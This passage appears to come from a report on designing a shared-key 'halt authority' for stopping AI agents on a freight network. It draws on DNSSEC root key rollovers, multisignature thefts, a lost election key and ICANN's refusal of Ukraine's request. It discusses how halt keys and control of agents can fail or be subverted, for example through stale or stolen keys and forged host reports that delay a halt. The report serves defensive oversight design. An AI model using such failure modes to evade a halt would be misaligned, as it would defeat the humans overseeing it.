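An operator can install a new trust anchor by hand, and IANA notes that software vendors often include the current ones in their regular updates. Most resolver programs can also learn a new key through the DNS itself, using a procedure published in 2007 as RFC 5011:

1. **Introduction.** IANA adds the new KSK to the root's list of keys. The old KSK still signs the list, and so vouches for the new one.
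2. **Waiting.** A resolver that sees the new key starts a 30-day timer. If a validly signed list arrives without the new key, the resolver forgets it and has to start again. After 30 days, the resolver adds the key to its trust anchors.
3. **Switch.** The new key starts signing the list and the old one stops. A resolver that holds both carries on as before.
4. **Revocation.** IANA marks the old key as revoked, and the old key signs the list once more alongside the new one. Nobody can revoke a key without having it. Resolvers stop trusting the revoked key and delete it after another 30 days.
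5. **Removal.** IANA takes the old key off the list.

The wait protects resolvers from a thief who steals the old key and uses it to vouch for a new one. If resolvers accepted the thief's key at once, the thief would stay in control after IANA revoked the stolen one. With the timer, the thief has to keep every genuine list from reaching a resolver for 30 days. The timer does not stop the thief from forging records with the stolen key in the meantime. If the freight network used the same procedure, a thief could halt the agents on the first day but could not take over the hosts' trust anchor for a month. The real keyholders would also need a month to install a replacement this way.

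A resolver must also keep a record of how long it has been waiting. Some cannot, because they lack permission to write to the disk or because their operators regularly replace the whole system with a fresh copy. Müller and colleagues found both causes among the resolvers that had trouble. They note that such disposable systems have become much more common since engineers wrote the procedure.

### The postponement of September 2017

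When IANA first signed the root in 2010, people generally expected it to replace the KSK after about five years. Planning began in 2013, stopped when the US government announced that it would give up its oversight of IANA's work, and resumed in 2015. The main dangers a design team identified in 2016 were that some resolvers might miss the new key and that the list of keys, which grows during a rollover, might become too large for some networks to deliver. In the worst case, up to 13% of internet users would be unable to look up names.

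Nobody could count the resolvers that had learned the key, because a resolver's trust anchors are a private setting. In April 2017 the IETF published a partial remedy, RFC 8145. A resolver that supports it regularly sends the root servers a query whose name contains the identifiers of the keys it trusts. A resolver that trusts only the 2010 key queries "_ta-4a5c", and one that also trusts the 2017 key queries "_ta-4a5c-4f66".

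By September 2017 about 1,300 addresses a day were sending these signals to A and J, two of the thirteen root servers. When the 30-day wait ended in August, the share reporting the new key rose steeply over two days, as the designers had intended. But about 8% still reported only the old key, and that share did not shrink. ICANN postponed the switch on 27 September, two weeks before it was due.

The evidence was weak. Eight per cent of 1,300 is about a hundred addresses, which might have belonged to a few hobbyists or to a provider with millions of customers. Only recent software could send the signals, so the sample left out older resolvers, which were probably more likely to have missed the new key. But waiting carried little risk because nobody had stolen the old key. If somebody had, ICANN would have had to weigh those hundred addresses against the chance of forged records.

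### One VPN app with an old key

The signals got worse over the following months. In ICANN's data from February and March 2018, about 509,000 of 1.2 million addresses, or 42%, reported only the old key. Many of them sent just one signal, which is odd for a resolver that serves other people.

ICANN's data contained only the signals, so Müller and colleagues compared them with all the queries that reached the B root server over four weeks. They picked out 6,702 addresses that had sent a single old-key signal and fewer than ten other queries. Apart from the signal itself and queries about the root, these addresses most often asked for two domains belonging to one virtual private network (VPN) provider. The team then examined the provider's Android app and found a copy of Unbound, a widely used resolver program, and a file with the 2010 key but not the 2017 one.

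The provider confirmed the finding in April and updated its products. The desktop update sharply reduced the number of old-key signals, and by mid-2018 their share had fallen back to about 8%.

ICANN went ahead that autumn, although the share that had led it to postpone the rollover a year earlier had not changed. Researchers had since studied who was sending the signals and estimated that the rollover would harm few users. The share alone could not show this, because one app on many phones and laptops can produce more signals than a provider's resolver that serves a whole city. A signal can also pass through other resolvers on its way to the root, which hides its origin, and anyone can forge one. Müller and colleagues found no sign of forgery but warn that an attacker could use false signals to influence whether a rollover goes ahead.

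A halt authority that relied on unsigned reports from hosts would have the same weakness. A company that wanted to delay the replacement of a halt key could make its hosts report that they were not ready.

### The switch of 11 October 2018

At 16:00 UTC on 11 October 2018, the root servers began to publish a list of keys signed by the new KSK. Resolvers did not all fetch it at once, because they may store the old list for up to 48 hours. About 7% of the measuring points had the new list within an hour, half had it after 16 hours and 99.5% after two days. One large European provider fetched the old list just before the switch so that it could watch how others fared for almost two days. Stale trust anchors therefore caused trouble hours or days after the switch.

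To see what happened, Müller and colleagues used RIPE Atlas, a network of small measuring devices (probes) that volunteers connect to their networks. About 10,000 probes sent queries through 35,719 resolvers. Every hour, each probe looked up one name with a valid signature and one with a deliberately broken signature. A resolver that validates signatures correctly answers the first query and rejects the second. One that answers both is not validating, and one that rejects the valid name is blocking its users' legitimate lookups.

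Of the 35,719 resolvers, 970 had validated correctly for 88 hours before the switch and then failed at some point in the next 56 hours. Another 747 stopped validating, so their users could still reach every website but lost protection against forged answers, probably without noticing.

The new key may not have caused all of these 1,717 changes. A resolver with a stale trust anchor usually queries the root for its keys repeatedly, so the team looked for such queries in traffic that the root servers had recorded. Queries of this kind rose to more than one and a half times their earlier level for 359 of the resolvers. Of these, 218 returned to normal within an hour. Another 138 took longer, with a median of over 39 hours, and three were still sending extra queries when the measurement ended. The quick recoveries suggest that operators were watching and repaired the fault, or that their customers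 complained.

Among the probes that used a failing resolver, 166 could turn to at least one that worked, and 175 had no other. More than 70% of those 175 had trouble for an hour or less. But RIPE Atlas volunteers tend to be more technical than most internet users, so an ordinary household might have had trouble for longer.

The best-known outage from the rollover hit customers of Eir, an Irish internet provider. Key queries from Eir's resolvers began to rise on 12 October, peaked a day after the switch and returned to normal after three days. During that time, at least one probe changed from Eir's resolver to a public one. Müller and colleagues call this a strong sign that failed validation caused the outage.

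The second danger the design team identified turned out to be small. The list of keys was largest, at 1,425 bytes, when IANA revoked the old key in January 2019. Of 17,925 measuring points, 67 could never fetch it afterwards, and the team found no validating resolver that failed because of it.

### From 15 million to a billion queries a day

The worst problem came after the switch, and nobody had foreseen it. Before the rollover, the A and J root servers received about 15 million queries a day for the root's keys. Within two days of the switch, this rose to 75 million. When IANA revoked the old key on 11 January 2019, the number passed 200 million within 24 hours, and in March it exceeded a billion a day, about 7% of traffic at those two servers. On 22 March IANA removed the revoked key from the root's list of keys, and to everyone's surprise the queries dropped immediately.

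The researchers traced some of the traffic by contacting the operators of the busiest sources. A French hosting company was running old resolver software whose logs were full of validation errors. At a university in the American Midwest, eight addresses belonged to virtual machines left running after a class exercise. When the staff switched the machines off, the extra queries from those addresses stopped.

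The team used the exercise instructions to reproduce the fault. They installed BIND, another widely used resolver program, with only the 2010 key and the same unusual combination of settings, and started it fresh 20 times. In some runs it sent a few key queries and then behaved normally. In others, almost every question from a user triggered a burst of key queries. The team suspected two separate bugs, one that probably caused the increases after the switch and the old key's removal, and another that caused the much larger surge while the revoked key was on the list. BIND's developers had not confirmed this by September 2019.

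The root servers could absorb the extra load because they have far more capacity than they normally use. A freight network might run a single small server to distribute its halt orders and keys. If hundreds of hosts with a stale key kept querying it, they could delay a genuine halt order to the other hosts.

### The return of the retired key

IANA had destroyed its last copy of the 2010 key by 14 August 2019. Yet at the end of July, almost 39% of the resolvers sending signals reported trusting it, and the share was growing.

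The main reason was software that came with both keys built in. Ubuntu 18.04, a Linux operating system with long-term support, included the 2010 key in its packages. A computer that had been running for 30 days while the list showed the key as revoked would have deleted the key. But anyone who installed the system after 20 February 2019 had less than 30 days before the revoked key was removed from the list, so their resolver never completed the procedure and kept the old key permanently. Verisign brought the old key back on its own public resolvers when it upgraded their software that June.

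The old key's return did no harm, because nobody could sign with it any more. But if IANA had revoked the key because it was stolen, every new installation from an old disk image would trust a key in the thief's hands, months after other resolvers had dropped it. Müller and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a revoked key on the list, marked as revoked, until almost all systems have deleted it. The revoked key also seems to have triggered the flood of queries, so keeping it on the list could prolong such a flood until operators replace the faulty software.

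### ICANN's verdict and the researchers' criticisms

Four days after the switch, ICANN announced that the rollover had caused minimal disruption. It knew of no significant number of users who had suffered lasting harm, and nothing had come near the failure level at which the community had agreed to reverse the change. In its March 2019 review, ICANN called the rollover "an overwhelming success" with "no significant outages".

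The researchers agree with this as far as ordinary users are concerned. Hundreds of resolvers failed, but they were a tiny share of the total and most recovered quickly. The outage at Eir, however, was arguably significant for its customers. Several of the researchers had themselves helped with the rollover by supplying data, and two worked for Verisign.

They criticize how little anyone could see. The signals came from an unknown mixture of resolvers and did not show how many users each one served. The design team had not predicted the surge in queries, and outsiders found much of its cause by examining traffic and writing to operators one at a time. If ICANN had looked only for complaints, it would have missed both the surge and the 747 resolvers that stopped validating, because neither produced many complaints.

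They made three further proposals. IANA could always keep a standby key on the list, so that resolvers would learn the next key years before they needed it. Operating systems should distribute the trust anchors, and applications should use the system's copy. Programmers should stop writing the key directly into their software, as the VPN provider had done. A search of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had found thousands of examples.

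### Why the second rollover took eight years

According to Verisign, IANA meant to replace the key every three years, so the second rollover should have come in 2021. ICANN gave the reasons for the delay in a presentation to NOG.fi, the Finnish network operators' group. The Trusted Community Representatives could not travel in 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic. The ceremonies returned to normal in 2022, and in 2023 IANA generated a new key, KSK-2023, but then abandoned it because the HSMs that held it were reaching the end of their supported life.

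An HSM does not reveal its key, so moving the key to a different manufacturer's device can be difficult. Participants had already created KSK-2023 at one site and carried it to the other when the plan changed. In April 2024 they introduced the successor HSMs and generated KSK-2024, which has now replaced the 2017 key. If a halt authority chose HSMs with no way to transfer the key, it might likewise have to visit every host because a supplier had discontinued a product.

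These delays came from the keyholders' side, but they did little damage because the 2017 key was still secure. If that key had been stolen in 2021, IANA would have had to use its emergency procedures while its representatives could not travel.

IANA gave the receivers more time for the second rollover. In 2017 it had planned to publish the new key in the root for three months before using it, and the postponement extended this to fifteen. KSK-2024 was published in the root for 21 months before the switch. For most of that period it could also serve as the standby key the researchers had asked for, since IANA could have switched to it early if something had happened to the old key.

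In July 2026, ICANN reported that more than 95% of the resolvers sending signals had adopted the new key, and that the figures closely followed those of 2018. The similarity offers limited reassurance, because in 2018 nobody knew how many users relied on the few per cent of these resolvers that had not adopted the new key. Cloudflare's *The keys to the Internet change on October 11, 2026* (2026) explains how users can test their own resolver with a newer method called Root Sentinel, which the IETF published as RFC 8509 in December 2018.

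Root Sentinel uses two specially named queries. A resolver that supports the method answers one only if it trusts a given key, and the other only if it does not. A resolver that answers both does not support the method. Unlike the older signals, the test starts from the user's side, so researchers can estimate how many people depend on an unprepared resolver. Its weakness at first was low coverage, as almost 98% of the 21,563 resolvers that Müller and colleagues tested in the spring of 2019 did not support it.

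### The switch of 11 October 2026

KSK-2024 began signing at 14:00 UTC on a Sunday. Four days later, ICANN announced that the switch had gone as planned. JPRS, Japan's domain registry, writes in *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) that ICANN also said it had received reports of some affected systems, was assessing them and would continue monitoring.

Other early accounts fit this description. Domain Brief's German newsletter article *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* reported no known major disruptions in the first days. By Tuesday morning, nobody had reported a problem with the new key on a mailing list where DNS operators discuss faults. But an administrator wrote in a forum for the email program Zimbra that validating servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older had been unable to look up signed domains since Sunday, and that mail was piling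 up.

Home routers were another weak point. On 12 October, Jukka Niiranen noticed that Reddit's main page loaded without its pictures. His year-old ASUS router trusted only the 2017 key, even though it was running the manufacturer's latest software, published six weeks before the switch (Niiranen, 2026, *ASUS missed the key*). The router could not look up the addresses of two of Reddit's image servers unless he told it to skip validation, but Google's and Cloudflare's resolvers could. Volunteers who maintain an alternative version of the ASUS software had added the new key in February, and Cloudflare had added it to its own resolvers in July 2024.

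This is one person's test of one model, but it shows why such faults are hard to diagnose. Some names still worked on the router, perhaps because it had stored earlier answers, so the problem looked like an unreliable website. The manufacturer had more than two years to add the key after IANA published it, and a customer who installed every update could not have known it was missing.

The second rollover is still under way. IANA plans to revoke the 2017 key on 11 January 2027, and the same step in the first rollover, in 2019, multiplied the queries to the root servers. Newer versions of the resolver programs may avoid this problem, but the ASUS router and the Zimbra servers suggest that many systems still hold only the old key.

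### A change of algorithm

Both rollovers replaced one RSA key with another. RSA is an older type of signature whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. ICANN now wants to change to ECDSA, which is based on elliptic curves and has much shorter keys and signatures. It published a proposal in February 2026 and, according to ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026), received 12 submissions, ranging from broad support to technical concerns. Domain Brief reports that ICANN intends to carry out the plan unchanged, generating the ECDSA key in 2027 and retiring the RSA key in 2029. According to the schedule in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, participants will delete the 2017 key on 29 April 2027 and generate KSK-2027 the next day at the same ceremony.

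Changing the algorithm requires more of resolvers than replacing the key. In 2026 a resolver needed only the new key, because any software that could check signatures from the old key could check signatures from the new one. For an ECDSA key, it also needs software that supports ECDSA. Most resolvers already have this, because many domains lower in the hierarchy use ECDSA, but old devices may not. DNSSEC's rules also require a zone to carry signatures from every algorithm on its list of keys, so the root will need both types of signature during the transition. This makes its answers longer, which renews the earlier concern that some networks cannot deliver long answers.

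ECDSA, like FROST and BLS, is not secure against quantum computers, so the root will probably need to change algorithms at least once more after moving to ECDSA. For a halt key on hosts that may stay in service for ten years, it would be easier to install post-quantum signature software from the beginning than to add it later, even if the keyholders did not use it at first.

### What a stale key would do to a halt order

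In both rollovers, the quorum created the keys, copied them between sites and produced the signatures on time for each switch. The 2017 postponement, Eir's outage and the flood of queries all came from receivers whose state nobody could see.

Failures in the DNS are easier to notice than failures in a halt authority. When a resolver lacks the new key, websites stop working, customers call and an engineer fixes it, often within the hour. When a freight host lacks the new halt key, its agents keep booking shipments as usual, so the fault stays hidden until the host rejects a genuine halt order. The 747 resolvers that stopped validating are a closer comparison than the 970 that failed, because they also kept working for their users without a safeguard.

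The freight network has four owners bound by a contract, and could keep a register of every host and the number of agents on it. ICANN could not ask this of the world's resolvers, and Müller and colleagues acknowledge serious concerns about signals that would reveal so much. Each host could send a signed report of the key it trusts, so that outsiders could not forge one. But a signed report is still only the owner's claim. A better test would be to send each host a real order, signed with the new key, to stop one harmless test agent, and check that the agent stops.

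Hosts set up after a key is replaced may still trust the old key. Suppose the keyholders replaced a stolen halt key in March, and in June the shipping line set up twenty hosts from a disk image made in January. Those hosts would accept the thief's commands and reject the keyholders'. Before it runs any agent, a new host should fetch the current key and check it through a route that does not depend on the old one.

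The best protection is to replace the public key as rarely as possible. A threshold signature lets members change while the public key stays the same. A multisignature needs an update on every host when a member changes, but a host that misses one update can still be halted. If the laboratory leaves and a new member takes its place, a host with the old list still recognises six of the seven keyholders, and any four of those six can halt it. After three missed replacements, it would recognise only four, and all of them would have to sign. After a fourth, it would recognise only three current keyholders, too few to halt it, but the four former keyholders still on its list could.

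## How groups of keyholders fail

A 4-of-7 rule protects the freight network only if the seven keyholders really are separate parties, can see what they are signing, still have their keys, and can resist anyone who wants them to sign or refuse. Much of the evidence on how these conditions fail comes from cryptocurrency companies, because they guard large sums with shared keys and thefts appear on public ledgers. The rest comes from an election among cryptologists and a wartime request to ICANN.

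### Five signatures from one company

Sky Mavis, the company behind the online game Axie Infinity, created Ronin for its players. Ronin is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep and check together. Players moved cryptocurrency between Ronin and the Ethereum blockchain through a program called a bridge. The bridge paid out only if five of Ronin's nine validators, the computers that check its transactions, had signed. On 23 March 2022, thieves produced five valid signatures and took 173,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the US dollar. Together these were worth more than half a billion dollars.

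Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022). The fifth signature came from a validator run by Axie DAO, a separate organisation associated with the game. In November 2021 Sky Mavis had more users than it could handle and asked the DAO for help. The DAO let Sky Mavis sign some transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. Ronin's *Back to Building*, a review of the theft, adds that the thieves got into Sky Mavis's systems by compromising one employee.

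A threshold of five was sensible in principle, because Sky Mavis's four validators could neither approve a withdrawal alone nor block one, which also took five. But the forgotten permission gave Sky Mavis a fifth signature, so anyone who broke into the company could get all five. If thieves had a 5% chance of breaking into each of nine independent validators, their chance of collecting five signatures would be about 0.003%. With breaking into Sky Mavis alone being enough, that chance would be at least 5%, roughly 1,500 times higher.

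Ronin named the small number of validators as the root cause of the theft. More validators would have helped only if other organisations had run them, because a thief who can compromise eleven of twenty-one validators through one company still controls a majority.

After discovering the theft, Sky Mavis raised the threshold from five to eight, as Fortune (2022) also reported. This made theft much harder but meant that any two validators could block withdrawals. Sky Mavis had originally chosen five because some validators fell behind the rest of the network. If each validator is independently available 90% of the time, the higher threshold raises the chance that too few are available to approve a withdrawal from 0.09% to 23%. Ronin could tolerate that for a while because it had already closed the bridge, and a late withdrawal is mostly an inconvenience. A halt authority should not let any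 two keyholders prevent a stop.

The lasting remedy is to have separate organisations hold the keys. Ronin aimed for 21 validators within three months and more than 100 eventually. This slows a halt authority down, because each organisation has its own night desk, lawyers and manager to contact, whereas one company with four keys can use them all as soon as it decides to.

Sky Mavis had no proper system for monitoring large withdrawals and noticed the theft only after six days, when a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. The freight companies would notice a false halt immediately but might not notice if somebody had copied four keys and was waiting to use them.

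Keyholders with separate owners can still fail together if they all run the same program. On 21 November 2026, Chainflip, a cryptocurrency exchange network whose validators hold shares of its signing keys, lost about $12.6 million. According to Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*, which draws on the company's own report, the attacker registered a new validator for the minimum deposit. It never joined the group entitled to sign, but it could connect to the validators in that group. A flaw in a third-party networking library then let the attacker extract their key shares and sign withdrawals that the network had never requested. This one flaw exposed enough shares to meet the signing threshold, so the signatures were valid.

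Swiss Post, the national postal service, has tried to avoid this problem in its online voting system. *REACTIVE*, a study by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira of the trustees who hold the keys to electronic elections, reports that Swiss Post keeps four keys on machines with four different operating systems. A flaw in Windows would therefore expose only one key. However, the teams in charge of the machines all appear to work under Swiss Post's authority, so this offers much less protection against an instruction from Swiss Post's management. The Swiss cantons hold further keys, which may provide some of the missing independence.

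A halt authority that wants two or three independent signing programs has to pay for them, keep them compatible and test every change on each, so urgent updates take longer. Multisignatures make this easier because each program only has to produce an ordinary signature, while different FROST programs would have to exchange several messages correctly during an emergency.

### Three signatures on the wrong transaction

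On 21 February 2025, staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit set out to approve what looked like a routine transfer in Safe{Wallet}, Safe's multisignature service. Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) explains that three of the six signers gave valid signatures to a different transaction from the one on their screens. That transaction gave the attackers control of the wallet, and they removed all $1.46 billion in it within 13 blocks, or less than three minutes. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korean hackers.

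According to Fortune (2025), the attackers tricked one of the senior developers who could update Safe's live website, took over that person's computer and added code to the site. They did not steal any signing keys. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* notes that they worked during the developer's usual hours to avoid attention. Their code affected only Bybit's wallets, so any other customer who tested the site would have found nothing wrong.

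Requiring more signatures might not have helped, because all six signers relied on the same website. The hardware devices that held their keys gave them a second source of information, but according to an account in Communications of the ACM, they approved the transaction without checking its full details on the device. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, also describe an attack that targeted what the signers saw and did not compromise the signatures themselves.

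A group's security depends as much on how a suspicious signer responds as on the number of signers. Suppose each of six signers has an independent 50% chance of noticing that a false transaction has been substituted for the real one, and someone asks them in turn until three have signed. If signers who notice simply decline, the request goes to the next person, and the false transaction gets its three signatures 66% of the time. If the first signer to notice warns the others and they stop signing, the false transaction succeeds only when the first three signers all miss the substitution, which happens 12.5% of the time. Keyholders who refuse a suspicious order should therefore have a quick way to alert the others.

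In October 2026 the makers of Electrum, a bitcoin wallet program, fixed a flaw that allowed a similar deception. A dishonest server could replace a pending payment with one to itself, and when the owner raised the fee to speed the payment up, the wallet presented the substitute for signing. Onchain Diary's *Electrum 4.8.3* reports that two users had noticed the problem and one had lost money. This was a much smaller case with a single signer, but again the owner's key never leaked.

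Later that month, thieves took $6.34 billion from the exchange Binance, over four times the Bybit loss. They spent months deceiving engineers rather than signers, using a tampered installer and a fake job interview. Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack*, based on the company's initial report, says they moved between engineers' computers with the help of an internal AI tool, found a credential for deploying software, and used it to push the transactions through. A halt authority would also have to protect the engineers who maintain the software between the keyholders and the hosts.

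The remedy for deception is a separate device that reads the message to be signed and shows its meaning without relying on the program that sent it. These devices can also be tampered with. White's *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets* describes losses from more than 300 signing devices, most or all of which seem to have come through one reseller in Southeast Asia. Researchers who opened some of them found an extra chip and antenna that captured the owners' secret recovery phrases and sent them over the mobile network. If all seven freight keyholders ordered their devices from the same shop, they would all be exposed to its weaknesses.

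A halt order can be easier to read than a cryptocurrency transaction. "Stop the shipping line's agents 1 to 40 until 06:00" fits on a small screen. Each keyholder might need two minutes to read the order on a second device and compare its hash with the other keyholders' by telephone. Four keyholders checking at the same time would delay the halt by about two minutes, rather than eight.

The Bybit signers thought they were moving money, but their signatures could also change who controlled the wallet. The freight network can limit this danger by restricting the halt key to stopping agents. An attacker who tricked four keyholders could then cause a needless halt but could not appoint new keyholders. Changing the keyholders would require a different key and perhaps a day's notice, a delay that would rarely matter in an emergency.

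An accurate display doesn't protect keyholders from a forged incident report. Some of them should confirm the incident using a source outside the requester's control, such as the hosts' own logs. This could take much longer than two minutes, so a network where delay is a bigger concern than needless halts might stop the agents first and check the evidence afterward.

### The cryptologists' lost key

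In autumn 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held an online election for three directors and four officers. The voting software, Helios, encrypted the ballots. Three trustees each held part of the key, and the software needed all three parts to decrypt the result. Voting closed on 16 November. Two trustees then supplied their decryption shares, but the third had lost their part of the key, so nobody could count the votes.

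The association apologised and declared the election void. It called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" (Turner, *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*). It held a second election with the same voters and candidates from 21 November to 20 December (IACR, 2025). The trustee who had lost the key resigned.

For the rerun, the association let any two of the three trustees decrypt the result and gave them clearer written procedures. The new rule allows two trustees to collude to read members' votes, which the old rule prevented. A reader commenting on Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, suggested a 3-of-5 rule instead. The table compares the three rules, assuming each trustee has a 5% chance of being dishonest and a 1% chance of losing their key.

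| Rule | Trustees needed to read votes | Lost keys that prevent a count | Chance of capture | Chance of no count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.013% | 3.0% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.73% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.001% |

The 2-of-3 rule makes a failed count about a hundred times less likely but capture almost sixty times more likely. With two more trustees, the association could have survived the loss of two keys and kept its protection against any two trustees colluding. But it would have had to find two more trustworthy people in the five days between the elections.

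Benaloh and colleagues had warned of this danger the year before. They call the arrangement IACR used even more fragile than a single key, because losing any one of several keys stops the count. In the simple repair they describe, three trustees sit around a table and each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left, so that any two of them together hold all three keys.

Spare copies can undo the division of a key if one organisation stores them all. In elections, voters tend to blame the organiser for a failed count, not the volunteer who lost a key, so organisers have a reason to keep copies. In a 2022 election in Franklin County, Idaho, only the trustees' fingerprints could unlock their devices, but the election administrator kept the devices in a safe with thumb drives containing the keys. Because the system had a threshold rule, it could have tolerated some losses without these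 copies. A freight company that wants a backup should keep it in its own second office, not with the regulator.

Spare shares usually save time in an emergency, because the network can go ahead without waiting for a particular person. Creating a threshold key takes time beforehand, since the keyholders must attend together or return for several rounds of messages. Keyholders also need to find out about losses before an emergency. The cryptologists discovered theirs only after a month of voting, when they needed the key. If each freight keyholder signed a harmless test order every month, a lost key would go unnoticed for a month at most.

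### Ukraine's request to disconnect Russian domains

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, ICANN received a letter from Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, asking it to revoke the Russian top-level domains .ru, .рф and .su, permanently or temporarily. He also asked ICANN to help revoke the certificates that secure websites under these domains, and to shut down the root servers in Moscow and Saint Petersburg. Fedorov argued that Russian propaganda had made atrocities possible and that these measures would lead people to more reliable sources.

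ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused Ukraine's request within days. OnlineDomain's *Ukraine asks ICANN for sanctions targeting Russia. ICANN refuses!* (2022) reproduces both letters. Marby refused partly because ICANN was unable to do some of what Ukraine asked. Independent operators run the root servers, and other companies issue the certificates.

This argument was weaker for the domains, because ICANN does handle changes to the root zone, so Marby relied on the rules instead. ICANN checks requests from the authorised parties within a country, and the agreed policies do not let it disconnect that country's domain on its own initiative or at another government's request. Marby warned that an exception would permanently damage trust in the system. He also turned Fedorov's argument around, saying that people in Russia needed broad access to the internet to find reliable information.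 Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off* highlights another reason, that ICANN has no authority to impose sanctions.

The Crypto Officers had no part in this decision. If ICANN had agreed to remove .ru, Verisign could have signed the altered root zone with keys that the officers had already approved. A published policy protected the root, as did ICANN's willingness to follow it under pressure from a government with a sympathetic cause. The keyholders of a halt authority would sign each order themselves, so they would face such pressure directly.

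They would also find it harder to refuse, because a halt authority exists to stop things, whereas Marby could say that ICANN exists to keep the internet working. The authority's members should therefore agree in advance on the grounds for a halt, such as agents breaking into other companies' systems, and on grounds that are never enough, such as the nationality of an agent's owner. A keyholder can then point to the agreement when a minister asks for a halt. A short list would help, because arguing over whether an incident fits the agreed grounds takes time.

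Ukraine had no legal power over ICANN, so the episode is weak evidence of how ICANN would respond to a government that did. Both sites that store the root key are in the United States, and so are the headquarters of ICANN and Verisign. A US court or agency could try to compel both organizations, much as the Commerce Department's order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

### What foreign keyholders can offset

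The Trusted Community Representatives are far more international. IANA lists 14 Crypto Officers and seven Recovery Key Share Holders from 17 countries. Only one of the officers and two of the share holders are American. Dmitry Burkov, a Russian, was one of the seven officers for El Segundo from 2010 to 2023, including when Ukraine made its request. He could not activate the key or block a ceremony on his own.

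So few of the officers are American that if the US government ordered an improper ceremony, at least two foreign officers would have to cooperate at Culpeper, or three at El Segundo. They could refuse to travel, and their refusal would attract attention.

The keyholders could not physically protect the key, though. A government willing to seize the safes and drill open the deposit boxes would not need the help of keyholders from Chile or Sri Lanka. If the seized HSMs still worked, it would not need the backups either, so the five-of-seven rule for using them would not stop it.

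Nationality is also an imperfect guide to which courts can reach a person. When IANA planned ceremony 41 in 2020, it counted three of Culpeper's seven officers as based in the United States, but its list shows only two of the seven as American. At least one foreign officer was therefore within reach of a US court. Replacing officers could change the mix of nationalities, because five of the twelve backup representatives are American and three are Dutch.

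IANA's ban on direct affiliation guards against pressure from an employer but still allows people who depend on PTI, ICANN or Verisign indirectly, such as through contracts or funding. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small profession, and a stricter rule might leave too few qualified candidates.

For a halt authority, the remedy is to spread the keys across jurisdictions, so that no single government can seize enough of them to sign or to block. This can slow a halt, since a keyholder abroad may need legal advice before stopping a foreign company's agents. But it can also make a halt at three in the morning easier. If the seven keyholders lived in three regions eight hours apart, in groups of three, two and two, and only one region slept at a time, at least four would always be awake, though under a 4-of-7 rule all four might have to sign.

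### Choosing independent keyholders

The freight network can test a proposed group by listing what each keyholder depends on and counting how many share each dependency. Suppose four signatures are enough to halt the agents and the seven bodies have the arrangements below.

| Keyholder | Where its signing system runs | Signing program | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Own equipment | A | Germany |
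| Shipping line | Cloud provider | A | Denmark |
| Customs broker | Cloud provider | A | Netherlands |
| Bank | Own equipment | B | Germany |
| Cloud provider | Own cloud | B | United States |
| Regulator | Own equipment | B | Germany |
| University laboratory | Cloud provider | C | United States |

The keyholders all have different owners, and no more than three share a country or program. However, four of the signing systems run on the cloud provider's machines. The provider's administrators might be able to halt the network by themselves, and they could certainly block a halt by switching those systems off. If the laboratory moved its system to its own equipment, the largest group would shrink to three, which can neither sign nor block under a 4-of-7 rule. Moving that system matters more than raising the threshold, which cannot reduce the risk below the chance that a single cause affects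 enough keyholders.

A count like this should cover at least the following:

- **Ownership and money.** Two subsidiaries of one company count as one keyholder, and so may a laboratory and the company that pays for most of its research.
- **Permission to sign for others.** Every delegation should have an end date after which it stops working automatically. Axie DAO's did not.
- **Software and equipment.** The count should include libraries, update services and resellers, which people tend to overlook because they did not choose them directly.
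- **Information.** If all seven learn about incidents from one monitoring company, a forged alert from that company could deceive them all.
- **Legal reach.** The relevant countries are those where the organisation is registered, where its officers live and where its key is stored.

Keyholders also need enough knowledge to disagree. Benaloh and colleagues find that election trustees often press the buttons officials tell them to press, on equipment the officials supply. Ordinary citizens seldom have the expertise to do more, but a panel of only experts may look like an elite and arouse suspicion. Benaloh and colleagues would prefer well-trained members of the public who choose their own devices and software, but they know of no election that works this way. The freight companies are better placed, since each can pay a trained officer and buy its own equipment.

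Benaloh and colleagues also suggest giving the shares to secure hardware devices from several manufacturers. The devices would publish a signed record of every use, and the system would rely less on forgetful or untrained people. However, they would decrypt whatever the administrator asked them to, and auditors would discover an improper request only afterwards. In a halt authority, such devices could guard the shares, but people would still have to decide whether to use them.

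Keyholders can lose their independence without anybody applying for a change of keyholder. A bank may move its systems to the cloud, a company may buy a competitor, or two officers may come to work for the same employer. The network should repeat the count every year and after any merger or change of supplier, and ask each keyholder to report such changes before they take effect.

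## Emergency committees that can pause blockchains

The thieves at Ronin and Bybit exploited shared keys to steal funds, but other cryptocurrency groups use shared keys to stop thefts in progress by pausing software that otherwise runs without anyone's permission. These groups are the closest working equivalents of a halt authority for AI agents. Because they act on public ledgers, outsiders can often see how long they took to act and how much money they saved.

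### Smart contracts and the people who can stop them

The software consists of smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out according to their code. When someone sends a smart contract an instruction, every validator runs the same code and should get the same result. The author cannot switch the contract off like a program on a server. Stopping it requires either a pause function that the author included in the code or the help of the validators.

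A contract with a pause function stores a marker, "paused" or "active", and checks it before each payment. Once the right people change the marker, payments fail for everyone. Three kinds of group can stop a contract or a blockchain:

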